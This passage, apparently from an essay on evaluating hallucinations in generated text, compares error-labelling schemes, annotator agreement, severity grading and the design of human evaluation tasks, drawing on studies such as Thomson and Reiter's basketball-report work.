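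It isn't clear that people would apply the label more consistently, though. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compares a language model's labels with human labels on records of AI agents doing industrial tasks. Agreement (kappa) was at least 0.595 for errors recognizable from a single place in the record, such as a wrong fact, but at most 0.211 for logical errors and errors of reference, which required comparing separate steps. The paper attributes the lower agreement to real ambiguity, because two qualified reviewers can disagree about whether a claim is an invention or a bad inference.

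Some of the low agreement could reflect a weak model, and logical errors are a wider category than self-contradictions. Still, the result fits Scarecrow, where annotators missed most of the contradictions that other annotators marked.

### Labels that name the check

A short list of labels has worked well for marking errors in basketball reports. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three crowd workers check each of 21 reports that programs had written from game statistics. The workers highlighted and corrected each error, then chose one of six labels: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error, not checkable, or other. A context error is a phrase that misleads because of what surrounds it, such as a sentence that seems to put Isaiah Thomas on the wrong team. The workers found 418 errors, or about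 20 per report, and their agreement on the type of error had a kappa of 0.79.

Most of these labels describe the kind of word that is wrong. Evaluators were also instructed to check the text against the real world rather than the program's data. One report stated that the Phoenix Suns would next play away against the Boston Celtics, although the program had no information about the next game. Thomson and Reiter call this "pure hallucination", but they would not have counted it as an error if it had been true. They think this rule matches what readers want. It also suits evaluators who know basketball, since they don't have to check whether a fact they already know appears in the data. For a summary of a patient's notes, checking against the notes would probably be safer.

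Most of the disagreement came from finding errors rather than naming them. For 160 of the 418 errors, two workers agreed on a label and the third did not. The third worker had marked nothing in 103 of those cases and had chosen a different label in only 51. Thomson and Reiter judged that the unmarked cases were usually real errors the worker had missed, which better label names wouldn't have prevented. Before counting disagreements, they also corrected marks that clearly broke their written rules, so the workers' raw agreement was lower.

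Kasner and colleagues adapted these labels for texts about weather, phones and football. Three of their six labels concern accuracy:

- Contradictory: the statement contradicts the data.
- Not checkable: the data can't confirm it.
- Misleading: it is technically true but leaves out something important or distorts the context.

The other labels are "incoherent", "repetitive" and "other". The label "contradictory" can easily cause confusion, because here it means a conflict with the data, while in Scarecrow and in Farrell's advice a contradiction is a conflict within the text. A name such as "contradicts the data" would be clearer.

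Written guidelines also affect what evaluators mark. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from their instructions to language models, Llama 3.3's F1 score against the researchers' own marks fell from 0.20 to 0.11, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.25 to 0.20. Even with guidelines, models labeled contradictory statements as incoherent and rounded figures as misleading.

For a machine-generated story, instructions based on the checks could read:

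- Conflicts with the text: highlight both passages, and check that the story doesn't explain the difference.
- Conflicts with the prompt: highlight the passage and copy the instruction it breaks.
- Conflicts with the world: give the correct fact for the time and place of the story, and where you found it.
- Can't tell: write down what you would need to look up.

Researchers should count uncheckable statements separately. Thomson and Reiter found that such statements in the generated reports they studied were usually errors, because the programs tended to invent results from games they had no data on. Sports journalists also make uncheckable statements, but more of theirs are probably true.

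Some researchers would prefer labels based on causes. Kim and colleagues asked 24 people who had written papers on hallucination which distinctions matter most, before showing them any scheme. The respondents generally thought it more useful to classify hallucinations by why they happen than by where. That makes sense for people who repair models, but an evaluator who sees "1903" in a story can't know whether the model never learned the date or swapped two digits. She can report that the date conflicts with the encyclopedia and leave the cause to someone who can test the model.

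### When an addition helps

Labels named after a check can still mislead if people treat every mark as an error. For example, translators sometimes add words to help their readers, so an added word isn't always an error.

*Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes work at Language Weaver, a commercial translation business. One of the programs pairs the words of a translation with those of the original and flags any run of two or more unpaired words. They tested it on 197 English sentences with Italian translations, 22 of which contained additions that translators had judged to be errors. It caught 17 of the 22, a recall of 77%, but also flagged 59 translations without such errors, so its precision was 22% (17 out of 76).

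In a separate set of newer translations, the program flagged several useful additions. One translation expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales". Another turned "A&E" into *pronto soccorso*, the Italian for an emergency department. The "Al's" in "Al's was around the corner" became *il negozio di Al* ("Al's shop"), because an Italian reader might not realize that Al's was a shop. Good translators make such additions deliberately, and they call the practice explicitation.

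By a strict standard, only three of the program's 59 false positives were helpful additions (explicitation). Others came from freer phrasing or from imperfect word matching, as when one English verb needed several Italian words. But even a perfect matching program would flag "New South Wales", so a human evaluator given the label "not in the source" would face the same difficulty.

Other additions are risky. One English sentence refers to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming a country, and the Dutch translation attributes the program to North Korea. The writer may well have meant North Korea, but Vasileva and Sim warn that naming it could be politically insensitive in some contexts. Another translation describes a balcony's view of the sea as "breathtaking", where the original mentions only a view.

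An evaluator could mark that the words in each of these are not in the source, and also record whether they are right. "New South Wales" would then be a correct addition, North Korea an addition to check against the rest of the article, and "breathtaking" an addition with no support. A researcher who wants only errors could easily leave out the correct additions. If evaluators used a single label for everything unsupported, someone would have to go back through all the marks to find them.

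### The cost of more labels

Careful checking is slow. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation*, report that an experienced annotator can need 30 minutes to check 300 words. Having three workers check a basketball report cost about $30 in payments and fees, and also took half an hour of a researcher's time.

Kasner and colleagues' crowd workers spent just over two minutes on each text, or about one second per word, while the workers who marked the basketball reports spent an estimated 25 minutes on each, or about five seconds per word. The basketball workers also agreed with each other more, though the two studies measured agreement differently and the basketball reports were full of errors. Giving evaluators more time may help more than refining the list of labels.

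Adding labels gives people more ways to disagree. Thomson and Reiter tried finer linguistic categories, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some annotators struggled to understand them. With a larger list, people disagreed even when they only had to check someone else's labels. For *HalluScope* (2026), three annotators reviewed the same 100 samples and decided whether the spans and their labels, chosen from 12 types, were correct. Two annotators accepted 80% of the samples and the other accepted 76%, and each pair agreed on between 66% and 76%.

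That sounds reasonable until one allows for chance. Two people who each accepted 80 samples at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of them. The pair who both accepted 80% agreed on 76%, so their kappa is

(0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

For the other two pairs, kappa works out to about 0.24 and 0.01. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when people accept nearly everything, but these figures still give little reason to trust any one annotator's choice among 12 types. *HalluScope* relies on the majority, which accepted 86% of the samples.

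Programs also do worse when their labels are scored. The best entries in SHROOM-Visions had an average correlation with the annotators' marks of 0.58 when labels were left out of the score, and 0.46 when the five types of error were included. In Kasner and colleagues' study, the models' correct marks overlapped with human marks by 51% when any label was accepted, and by 24% when the labels had to match.

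A researcher who needs fine distinctions could ask evaluators for a few broad labels and have one trained person subdivide them later. This would at least let the evaluators concentrate on finding errors, the step at which Thomson and Reiter's workers most often failed.

### How bad is the error?

In a count of errors, a misspelled street name counts the same as a wrong dose of medicine. Reiter points out that a program with more hallucinations can be the better choice if fewer of them do damage. Evaluators can record the difference by grading how serious each error is.

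Translation researchers have used such grades for years. The widely used MQM scheme grades errors as major, minor or neutral. Kasner and colleagues used translations that professionals had graded with a simpler scheme, in which a major error makes the text hard or impossible to understand and a minor one leaves the meaning clear. In one Spanish translation, a professional marked *nodó* as a major error. The English was "nodded", and *nodó* looks like "nod" with a Spanish ending.

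These definitions measure how well the reader can follow the text, not how much harm it could do. If a translation changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50, the sentence is still clear, so an evaluator who applied the definitions literally would call the error minor.

For factual texts, grades based on consequences make more sense. Reiter mentions a study of tourism texts that graded each error as having a low, medium or high impact on the business. The right grade then depends on how people will use the text. The wrong date for Tombaugh hardly matters in a scene about Otto, but it would be serious in an astronomy textbook.

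It is better to keep an error's severity grade separate from its label. Suppose one program makes ten minor errors and another makes one critical error. The second program looks better if a critical error counts as much as five minor ones, but worse if it counts as much as twenty. Publishing separate counts of minor and critical errors lets readers choose their own weights.

### Setting up the task

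Labels and grades can't make up for a badly designed task. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots' answers in three rounds, with different tasks and scoring forms. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance, consistency, and whether an answer had support. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on how an answer looked and missed well-written mistakes.

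One remedy might be to have evaluators make a separate pass for each check, one with only the text, one with the source beside it, and one with a search engine. This would take longer, but they wouldn't have to keep several standards in mind at once.

Both the number of readers and the way researchers combine their marks matter. Thomson and Reiter recommend three people per text, since using five made little difference to their results. However, their workers had passed a strict test, which required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a sample text. Of the 18 who took it, ten made no effort and four tried but failed.

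If three such workers each find 70% of the errors independently, at least one of them will find 97%. But at least two will find only

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ ≈ 78%

Keeping only the errors that most readers marked would therefore discard about a fifth of those that someone had found. The loss could be far greater for self-contradictions. With Scarecrow's average recall of 9%, three readers would together notice about 25% of the contradictions, but two or more would notice the same one only about 2% of the time. Collecting every mark and having someone check each one is better than taking a vote.

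Evaluators who look for contradictions also need the whole text, which Farrell's students didn't have. To check claims about the world, they usually need only an excerpt with a little context. A researcher with a long novel could have every evaluator read all of it but divide the fact-checking by chapter.

The set should include human-written texts, and evaluators shouldn't know which ones they are. The marks on these texts show roughly how often evaluators object to good writing. The human-written texts should match the machine's in genre, length, period and editing. The single story from the 1950s was a weak comparison because it lacked such a match. Thomson and Reiter planned to add human-written reports for comparison. Researchers can test software the same way. For *HalluPeer* (2026), experts inspected 200 of the passages that a detector had flagged as hallucinations in human-written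 reviews of scientific papers.

Human writers can also plant errors on purpose, which lets researchers measure evaluators' recall against a known list. SHROOM-Visions included 400 such texts in each of its four languages. Vázquez and colleagues report that annotators agreed better on these than on the models' own output. The planted errors may have been more clear-cut, in which case evaluators' recall on them would overestimate their recall on the models' own errors.

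Finally, if the purpose is to find errors, evaluators should have a dictionary and internet access, and be told to treat unfamiliar wording as correct until they have checked it. Access alone may not be enough, because people who think they know a word might not look it up. Thomson and Reiter tried giving workers a glossary to settle arguments over words like "frontcourt", but dropped it partly for this reason. The rule should therefore apply to any wording an evaluator is about to mark, even if she feels sure of its meaning, as she might if she thought a "brown study" was a room.
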